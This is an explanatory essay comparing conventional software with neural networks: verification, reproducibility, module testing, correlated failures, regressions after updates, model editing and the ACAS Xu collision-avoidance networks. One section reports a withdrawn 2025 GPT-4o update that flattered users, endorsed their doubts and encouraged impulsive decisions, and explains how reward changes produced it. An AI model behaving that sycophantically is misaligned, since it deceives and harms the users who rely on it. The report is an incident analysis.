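A network verifier takes a set of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove the property for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. Suppose the lender wants to know whether customers with at most 2,000 dollars in each account can earn more than 1.5 bonus points. The verifier first works out the range of each unit's output. All three outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. This limit is above 1.5, so it doesn't settle the question. It combines the highest outputs of the first two units with the lowest output of the third, and the three can't occur together.

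The verifier then splits the problem on the third unit:

- If the unit is on, x + y exceeds 3. Neither balance exceeds 2, so both must exceed 1. All three units are on, and the customer earns exactly 1 point.
- If the unit is off, x + y is at most 3. With both other units on, the customer earns x + y − 2 points, which is at most 1. With only one of them on, she earns at most 1, and with neither, 0.

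No customer in the set can earn more than 1 point, so the property holds. An engineer would reason about the "if" statements the same way. In a large network, the verifier splits only on units that could be either on or off for the inputs being checked, and it drops a branch once the estimates show whether the property holds there. In the worst case, each split still doubles the work.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for these tools. The networks in the main track ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines estimates and splitting as described above, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. One set of small sentence classifiers supplied 1,080 of the problems, and without that set, the tool solved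 91%.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within given bounds | 12 of 12 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every colour value | 123 of 200 |
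| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the picture | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one and all of the picture's values | 18 of 18 |

How hard a problem is depends on more than the network's size. The winner had less trouble with the largest network than with transformers that had about a two-thousandth as many parameters. Some networks in one problem set, Relusplitter, were rewritten to compute the same function with more units that could be either on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove. Another set encodes 3-SAT puzzles, a notoriously hard type of logic puzzle, as networks with a single hidden layer. A fast method for proving properties of any ReLU network would therefore also solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

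The success rate does not carry over to networks in general, because the people who proposed the problems hand-picked them. Some removed pictures that a simple method could already verify, which made their sets harder. Others trained networks to make verification easier, which can reduce accuracy. One classifier of small photographs, trained to resist changes of 8/255, labeled 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of the test pictures that no such change would alter the correct label.

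Verifiers are programs and have faults too. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect or unsupported answer for the competition's winner, 58 and 94 for two established tools, and 955 for an early prototype with a bug in its counterexample reporting. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool managed 123. The people who built that problem set had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of catching a false claim there. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, as Coq and Isabelle do.

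Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It solved 3,108 problems and is not on the list of tools that gave incorrect answers. De Millo and colleagues worried about proofs that nobody reads, and people may not have read much of this verifier either.

Even a sound proof can describe a machine slightly different from the real one. Many verifiers assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but the computer rounds, so for an input very close to a boundary, the rounded calculation may fall on the other side. The CompCert error with the 16-bit field had a similar cause.

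Engineers can therefore prove things about both programs and networks by dividing the inputs into cases, so the difference is one of degree by the definitions used here, though it is large in practice. The seL4 proof covers everything its specification requires of the kernel, for every input. A proof about a picture classifier typically covers only one picture and its near neighbours. Much of this gap comes from the classifier's lack of a specification rather than from the network. In the control problems, where people could define safety for every state, the tools covered the whole permitted range of states.

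### Running the same input again

All of this assumes that an input determines the output, which can be false for programs that do several things at once. Suppose the day's loan total is 100 and two clerks each approve a loan of 10 at the same moment. Each clerk's process reads the total, adds 10 and writes the result back. If one process finishes before the other starts, the total becomes 120. If both read before either writes, it becomes 110. The order of steps is in effect part of the path, and the tester does not choose it. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

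Such faults often vanish when someone tries to reproduce them. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray of Tandem Computers called them Heisenbugs. He examined error logs from a printing program in which a second process repeated the work whenever the first one failed. Of 132 software faults, only one caused the second process to fail as well. The software was mature, so its developers had presumably already removed most of the repeatable faults, but the result still contradicts the belief that a program in use always does the same thing with the same input.

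Users of language models also see different answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, since the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Answers may still vary when developers switch this off and always take the most probable token (greedy decoding).

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much a model's results vary with hardware and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, or nearly three problems. The lengths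 of its answers also varied by thousands of tokens. In a 32-bit format, both variations disappeared on this test, and only small ones remained on two others.

The cause is rounding. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. If a computer adds 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adds 1, the small numbers total 0.0043, more than half that gap, so the result rounds up to about 1.0078. If it adds 0.0027 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0016 then rounds back to 1 as well. A different set-up may add the same numbers in a different order. In one case that Yuan and colleagues show, "know" led "have" as the next word by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so everything the model wrote afterwards could differ.

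A user of an online service usually can't see or control these conditions. According to Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed most of the variation to the load on the server, and rejected the common explanation that processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. As the number of other users changes, so does the batch size, which changes how the software divides up long sums.

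Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the order of the sums independent of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers did this in SGLang, a program for running language models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) confirms that such systems can give bit-for-bit identical outputs, "but not without cost", and claims in its title that deterministic answers are harmful. Exact repetition has at least one use besides debugging, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper version of a model.

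The variation that researchers traced in 2025 therefore comes mostly from the software and hardware around the model, and nothing in the learned weights requires it.

Reproducing a failure is more useful for predicting the next one in a program than in a network. In a program, an engineer can often read off the conditions that led to the failure and so learn which other inputs take the same path. In a network, she can list exactly which units were on, but if the network is large, that pattern may occur for hardly any other input that people would supply.

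## Do tests of the parts tell us about the whole, and do repairs hold?

Most engineers divide a large program into modules rather than reason about every path through it at once. They test each module alone and rely on those results when they join the modules. If a test fails, they repair that module and expect the others to work as before. Many people believe that neither testing parts alone nor repairing them one at a time works with learned models.

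### Testing one part at a time

Suppose one module of the lender's program reads an application and computes the debt ratio, and another uses the ratio to make a decision. The programmers agree on an interface. The first module must accept any application with a positive income and return the correct ratio, and the second must make the right decision for any correct ratio. If both modules do this, together they will decide correctly on every application with a positive income, and neither programmer has to read the other's code. In general, if module A turns every input with property P into an output with property Q, and module B turns every input with property Q into an output with property R, then running A and then B turns every input with property P into an output with property R.

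This saves a lot of testing. If three modules handle unrelated parts of an application and each has 100 cases worth testing, the programmers need 300 tests. Trying every combination would take a million. But the results carry over only if the interface covers everything that matters, which it did not when Ariane 5's engineers reused a module from Ariane 4.

A learned model can be a module too. An obstacle detector receives a picture and returns a label, which is all the braking program needs from it. Lewis and colleagues sorted their quality attributes into 80 groups and judged that developers could test 44 of them on the learned component itself, while 10 made sense only for the complete system. Some qualities of the complete system also place requirements on the component. For example, developers cannot tell from the detector alone whether a product can share a computer with other products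 without harming them, but the need to share may limit how much time and memory the detector can use. This quality comes from a standard for ordinary software, so learning is not what makes it difficult to test on one part.

However, a detector's developers can rarely promise that its output always has property Q. They can promise a failure rate instead, but reasoning from P to R then requires a different kind of argument.

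### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that engineers cannot isolate the parts of a trained system. A model mixes its inputs together, so if the distribution of one input's values changes, retraining may change the weight on every other input. They called this entanglement and summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on AI failures that monitoring does not detect, Bajaj considers entanglement still relevant to language models.

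In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Saleema Amershi and colleagues similarly concluded that AI components are harder to handle as separate modules than ordinary software components are. When one model's output feeds into another, improving the first model can make the whole system worse, because the second was tuned to the old output. The researchers relied on what practitioners at Microsoft told them in interviews and a survey, and did not count how often this happens.

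The lender could run into this problem with a single input. Suppose a credit bureau supplies the debt ratios but leaves out credit card debt, so every figure is 0.05 too low. The loan officers who made the past decisions knew the true ratios. A classifier trained on the bureau's figures therefore learns a cutoff of 0.37, which gives the same decisions as a cutoff of 0.42 on the true ratios. When the bureau corrects its mistake, the classifier starts rejecting everyone with a true ratio between 0.37 and 0.42, although nobody has changed it.

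A programmer could create the same trap by noticing some bad loans and lowering the threshold in the written rule to 0.35. Programs often depend on what a module happens to do instead of what its interface specifies. But the programmer would know about the adjustment and could document it in a comment. Training makes such adjustments for every input at once, including adjustments that compensate for faults nobody has noticed. That makes entanglement much more common in learned models, but it is a difference in degree.

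The parts of a neural network have no stated interfaces, so nobody can test a single layer on its own. Badly structured programs, such as the Therac-25 software with its shared variables, are almost as hard to test in parts.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty inputs

A stated interface doesn't help if nobody checks that its two sides match. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused major problems for airlines, hospitals and supermarkets, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this happened.

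The software included a program on each computer, the sensor, which ran partly in the core of Windows. CrowdStrike could send the sensor new detection rules without changing its code. Each rule was a set of patterns, which a component called the Content Interpreter compared with information about activity on the computer. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. The file that defined this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

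The mismatch got through several checks:

- Developers ran 12 automated test cases. All of them had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value.
- The new type passed a stress test on a variety of operating systems and workloads.
- The first several rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers worked, because they also had a wildcard in that field.
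- A program called the Content Validator checked each new rule against the definitions file, and so assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The interpreter tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of the list, and the invalid memory read crashed the whole computer.

The validator correctly checked the rules against the definitions, and the interpreter worked on every rule that testers gave it, but the combination failed because nobody had compared the two counts. This case shows that tests of a program's parts don't establish that the whole will work.

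The repair supports the common view better, because CrowdStrike's engineers could identify a whole class of possible failures from one failure and rule it out. On the day of the outage, they developed a check that compares the two numbers whenever they build the sensor. They also used it to confirm that no other type of rule, on any platform, had the wrong number of inputs. They now require a test with a specific pattern for every field, which adds one test per field rather than one per combination of fields.

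### From the parts' failure rates to the whole's

Engineers can sometimes calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts alone. *Theory of Software Reliability Based on Components* (Hamlet, Mason and Woit, 2001) gives one method. A component's supplier cannot know which inputs each buyer will send it, so the supplier divides the possible inputs into groups, called subdomains, and publishes a failure rate for each. The buyer works out how often the other components will produce inputs in each subdomain and uses those frequencies to take a weighted average of the published rates.

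Suppose the lender buys a decision module that fails on one in 10,000 ratios up to 1 and on one in 100 ratios above 1. If 1% of the applicants have ratios above 1, the module's failure rate will be

(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002

or about two in 10,000. If 10% of them do, it will be about 11 in 10,000. The supplier doesn't have to test the module again for each lender.

The calculation assumes that the module fails at the same rate across all inputs in a group. If the module fails only on ratios above 5, a lender with many applicants between 1 and 2 will get far fewer failures than predicted, and a lender with many above 5 will get far more. The basic theory also assumes that components do not affect one another through shared memory, and that one component's failure does not make another's more likely.

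All of this can also apply to a learned component. Wiesbrock calculated the same weighted average for a classifier of cats and dogs. But suitable groups are harder to find for a learned model. A programmer can start from the conditions in the code, whereas the testers of the pedestrian detector had to guess which features of a scene might matter. Failure rates may still vary widely within a group such as "small pedestrians".

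### Separately built, wrong together

The assumption that components fail independently matters most when engineers add spare components for safety. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with the radar programs that Ammann and Knight later used to map failure regions. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions without discussing the work with one another. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

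Twenty-three of the versions were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which other researchers had already tried out.

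Uneven difficulty is enough to produce the effect even if no programmer influences another. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each version then has a failure rate of one in 1,000. Two versions will fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate we would get by multiplying their individual failure rates.

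*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When the 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same geometry error. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25.

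Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote among three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. These figures make voting look slightly more effective than it is. Since 27 of the programs never failed on their own, 10,296 of the groups contained at least two faultless programs and so always had a correct majority. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, also accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Two correct programs can easily outvote such an outlier, but groups whose members shared a fault still failed on up to 419 inputs.

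Language models also share errors when they answer questions themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured shared errors in answers to legal questions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured them in forecasts.

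| Work | What the researchers compared | Measure | Found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 programs by students | Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | about 126 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 programs by coding agents | Inputs on which two or more failed | 429 | about 115 |
| Kim and colleagues, first leaderboard | 349 language models | Same wrong option when both were wrong | 42% | 13% |
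| Kim and colleagues, second leaderboard | 71 language models | Same wrong option when both were wrong | 60% | 33% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models in the vote | Same wrong option among the models that failed | 87% | not given |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 language models, 568 forecasts | Correlation of errors | 0.77 | 0 |

The measures are too different to show whether models share more errors than programs do. The chance figures for multiple-choice questions assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, but some are more tempting than others, so even students who sat an exam in separate rooms would tend to choose the same wrong answers. Forecasters who all answer 50% make identical errors, so part of the 0.77 correlation may reflect how unpredictable the events were. The researchers say the correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3,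 but that range comes from earlier work.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for a shared company or a similar design. On 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An engineer who adds a second model or a second hand-written program as a safeguard should therefore measure how often the two fail together.

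### Do fixed bugs stay fixed?

A correct repair to a program usually lasts, but programmers often get repairs wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues sampled fixes for post-release bugs in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and reported that at least 15% to 24% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Of the incorrect fixes, 43% could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Programmers did worst with bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks, getting 39% of those fixes wrong. Programmers who had never worked on the files they were fixing made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

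These were mature systems with experienced programmers, so the belief that a repaired bug stays repaired is too optimistic, though it is right about most fixes. Programmers also protect a fix with a regression test, which reruns the failing case after every later change. Developers of learned models can keep similar tests and rerun them after each round of training, but they have a harder time judging what else a change has affected.

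### Right before the update, wrong after it

Researchers call a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give three from the update of Alibaba's Qwen model from version 2.5 to 3:

| Task | Old answer (right) | New answer (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
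| Name the loudest animal on Earth | Blue whale | Howler monkey |
| Work out a teacher's weekly income from 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students paying $15 each | 7,425 | 2,925 |
| Write a program to count collisions when n cars meet n cars coming the other way | n × n | n(n − 1)/2 |

The new model's figure for the teacher equals the result of counting one weekday instead of five. Nothing about the question suggests that a newer model would make this mistake when an older one had not.

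Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of models with seven to nine billion parameters. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks kept for analysis, and each update failed between 10 and 17 of those, or at least 8%. They ran each version once, always taking the most probable token, so rounding may have caused some of the changes in results. They also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities, but found none that worked best for every task and update.

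Negative flips also occur when engineers replace one part of a larger system. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied retrievers, which search a collection for passages that another model can use to answer a question. They compared learned retrievers with BM25, a hand-written formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question. BM25 found a relevant passage among its top ten results for 1,600 of 3,452 questions, and E5, a learned retriever, did so for 2,959. E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions where BM25 had failed, but failed on 63 (3.9%) of those where BM25 had succeeded. When only the top result counted, E5 failed on 28.6% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded, and BGE, another learned retriever, failed on 37.5%.

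The researchers also made small changes to BM25. Changing one of the formula's two constants from 1.5 to 1.2 broke 20 of the 1,600 successes, and changing the other from 0.75 to 0.65 broke 23. So specified software can have negative flips too, even when both versions follow their formulas exactly. The learned retrievers broke more, between 63 and 97, but they replaced the whole method, and the researchers didn't test replacing BM25 with a different hand-written method. In each case, engineers choose the new version because it does better on average, and they have no exact specification of which passages it must find.

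Keeping the old version alongside the new one can limit the damage. Combining BM25's ranking with BGE's cut broken successes from 97 to 23, but the net gain in successes also fell, from 1,177 to 873. Returning both lists in full broke no successes, but gave the next model up to twice as many passages to process.

### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by the company's count. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company built and checked the update.

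OpenAI's developers usually test many small training changes separately, then combine the successful ones in a single model. This time the changes included fresher data, better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward is a training score that makes the model more likely to give similar answers again. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

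The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including most of those for behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought something about its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results from users. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model explicitly discouraged it.

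The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

As with CrowdStrike, the parts passed their tests but failed in combination. In Bajaj's terms, both failures were "incidental", because a suitable check was possible but nobody had added one. But CrowdStrike's engineers could identify the two numbers that did not match. OpenAI gave only an early assessment that each change "may have played a part", and its account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy, but not a check that would rule out every unwanted effect of combining rewards.

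Restoring the old version was a reliable repair, but it also removed whatever the update had improved. Engineers can also restore an old version of any program.

### Can a repair be local?

The lender's classifier mistakenly approves applicants with ratios between 0.40 and 0.42. Changing the parameter a from −8.4 to −8 moves the cutoff to 0.40, which corrects these decisions without affecting any others. The lender could also leave the classifier alone and put a written rule in front of it. Local repairs to learned systems are therefore possible in principle.

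The second approach works for large models too. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes ReFrain, a method that leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate decision about whether to withhold its answer. The added decision can withhold a right answer but can never replace it with a wrong one.

Editing the weights is harder. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. For an input k, it returns Wk, but the editor wants it to return v. The smallest change that achieves this is

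W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Any other input q to that layer then receives a share of the same correction, equal to (k·q)/(k·k). Suppose k is (1, 0). If q is (0, 1), the share is zero and the repair doesn't affect q. If q is (0.6, 0.8), the share is 60%. Whether the repair stays local depends on how much the network's representations of different subjects overlap, and nobody designed them to be separate.

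In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues used a refined version of this formula to change single facts in a language model, such as the city in which it placed the Eiffel Tower. The edits usually carried over to rephrased questions and left most unrelated facts alone. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether the model also changed its answers about facts that follow from an edit. If an edit gives someone a new father, for example, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too. The editing methods often failed this test. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues made many edits in succession and found that the model lost earlier edits and other abilities slowly at first, then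 abruptly.

Programmers have versions of both problems, since a fix may be too narrow or may break something else. But they can list what a change might affect by searching the program for every use of a variable. For a large network, that list would include nearly everything, so developers have to find the real effects by testing.

They can also retrain the model with a limit on negative flips, but *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that protecting a classifier's performance on old categories may leave it worse at learning new ones. Repairing sycophancy may involve a similar trade-off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two reasons why a model changes its answer. It may give up a right answer because the user objects without offering new information, or it may correct a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence.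 Training a model not to give in to objections can also make it less likely to correct itself when given evidence. A developer who tested only whether the model still gave in would think the repair had worked.

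## What happens when the same task is done both ways?

Most of the programs and learned models compared so far do different jobs, which may explain why they fail differently. ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft, is a rare exception. Its designers stored its decisions in a large table, and researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table.

### The table

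Once a second, ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five advisories about another aircraft nearby (the intruder). Four of them are to turn left or right, at either 1.5 degrees per second (a weak turn) or 3 degrees per second (a strong turn). The fifth is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

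Nobody wrote rules for when to turn. The designers used a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities. They set costs for collisions and for disruptive alerts, and a computer calculated a score for each advisory in each state. The standard equation for such scores is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, which is negative for a collision or an alert. P is the probability that state s′ follows if the drone takes advisory a in state s. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the advisories available in each of those states. The score therefore accounts for later advisories as well as the current one, and the system picks the advisory with the highest score.

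*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. After designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still held five scores for each of 120 million states and took up over two gigabytes. A modern computer can easily store that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and a version for existing hardware would have to fit in about 120 megabytes.

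People wrote the model and the costs behind the table, and a stated calculation produced its 600 million scores without any training on examples. Nobody could learn from reading the scores why the drone should turn. People also added a few rules by hand, including one that penalises "clear of conflict" during an alert if the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on. ACAS Xu can show what changes when engineers replace an exact table with a trained approximation, for which the table serves as a complete specification. It cannot show whether hand-written logic fails more predictably than a learned model, because the table is not hand-written logic.

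### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first trained one large network, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each small network takes the other five quantities as input and returns five scores. The training paper describes layers of 45 ReLUs, but the versions that later researchers analysed have six layers of 50. Together, those 45 networks have about 600,000 parameters, a thousandth of the number of scores in the table.

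Two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can make the network select the wrong one. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily when those errors lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. In the large network, this increased the share of turning advisories that matched the table from 72–74% to 90–94%.

The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, it had 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table. The penalty for passing within 4,000 feet caused part of the problem because it makes the table's scores jump. The networks compute continuous functions, so they reproduced the jump badly, and this made their scores less accurate elsewhere too. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the networks' output with a written formula.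 After this and another change to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, about the same as the table's.

### Ten properties

Simulations can show that the ACAS Xu networks do as well as the table on average, but not that they never give a dangerous advisory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an early network verifier that splits a problem into cases only where it has to, and they used it to check ten properties of the networks.

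| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
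| 4. Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. "Strong right" if a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | not given |
| 8. After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | 1 | False | 11 hours |
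| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, after "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The two properties were false for different reasons. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but people judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was therefore in the property. For property 8, the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

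### Listing every input

A much simpler method is to try every input, if there are few enough. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a step in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest value in the table's grid. With 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each speed, the network can only ever receive

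32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

different inputs. Running a network with five layers of 50 units on all of them took 0.38 seconds on one processor core. A network with seven layers of 100 units took 0.87 seconds. The results settle any property of a single advisory, including properties that nobody has thought of yet. By contrast, a conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check property 9 alone on the larger network. Listing inputs also avoids the rounding errors that can mislead a verifier, because it runs the same calculation that the aircraft would.

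The researchers could not get the original training data for regulatory reasons, so they trained their own networks on tables from an adapted version of HorizontalCAS. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this open-source system as a proof of concept inspired by early prototypes. The smaller network gave the same advisory as the table on 96.9% of the inputs, and the larger one on 98.5%. An engineer could list every disagreement, about 27,000 for the smaller network and 13,000 for the larger, and so know exactly which inputs will fail for these networks, at least as measured against the table.

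Julian and colleagues thought their networks sometimes did better than the table because they varied smoothly between its grid points. Rounding to the same grid removes that advantage. Jia and Rinard reply that the table also uses the nearest grid point, and that this had worked well enough in simulations.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Property 3 covers head-on encounters only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 960 or more. The two aircraft are then less than a second from meeting, so a turn of 3 degrees per second would come far too late. Failing property 3 would be alarming, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a network avoids head-on collisions, because the network may have steered the drone into danger during the previous minute.

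In Jackson's relation, the ten properties belong to the specification S, while the requirement R is that the aircraft do not collide. Meeting R also depends on how the aircraft move, which is part of E. Each advisory changes the drone's course, which changes the next input, and also determines which network runs next. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that there was still no proof that the networks would prevent every collision.

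Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply one by working backwards from collisions:

1. They round the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading before the network receives them, at first to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All the states that round to the same values form a cell, in which a given network always gives the same advisory.
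2. They divide all possible collisions, meaning states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation, into 1,267,200 small sets. Each set also has an assumed last advisory.
3. For each set, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone was following that advisory.
4. They run the networks on every cell that those earlier positions touch, and keep only the cells where a network really would have given the advisory.
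5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until no cells remain, which proves that the rounded system cannot reach that set of collisions, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.
6. If they reach the beginning of an encounter, they replay it forwards with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, they use finer rounding and search again.

The analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the drone also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and that the sensors are perfect. It checked for collisions only once a second. No system could keep the drone safe from a faster intruder that tried to hit it, but a good system should avoid an intruder that flies straight.

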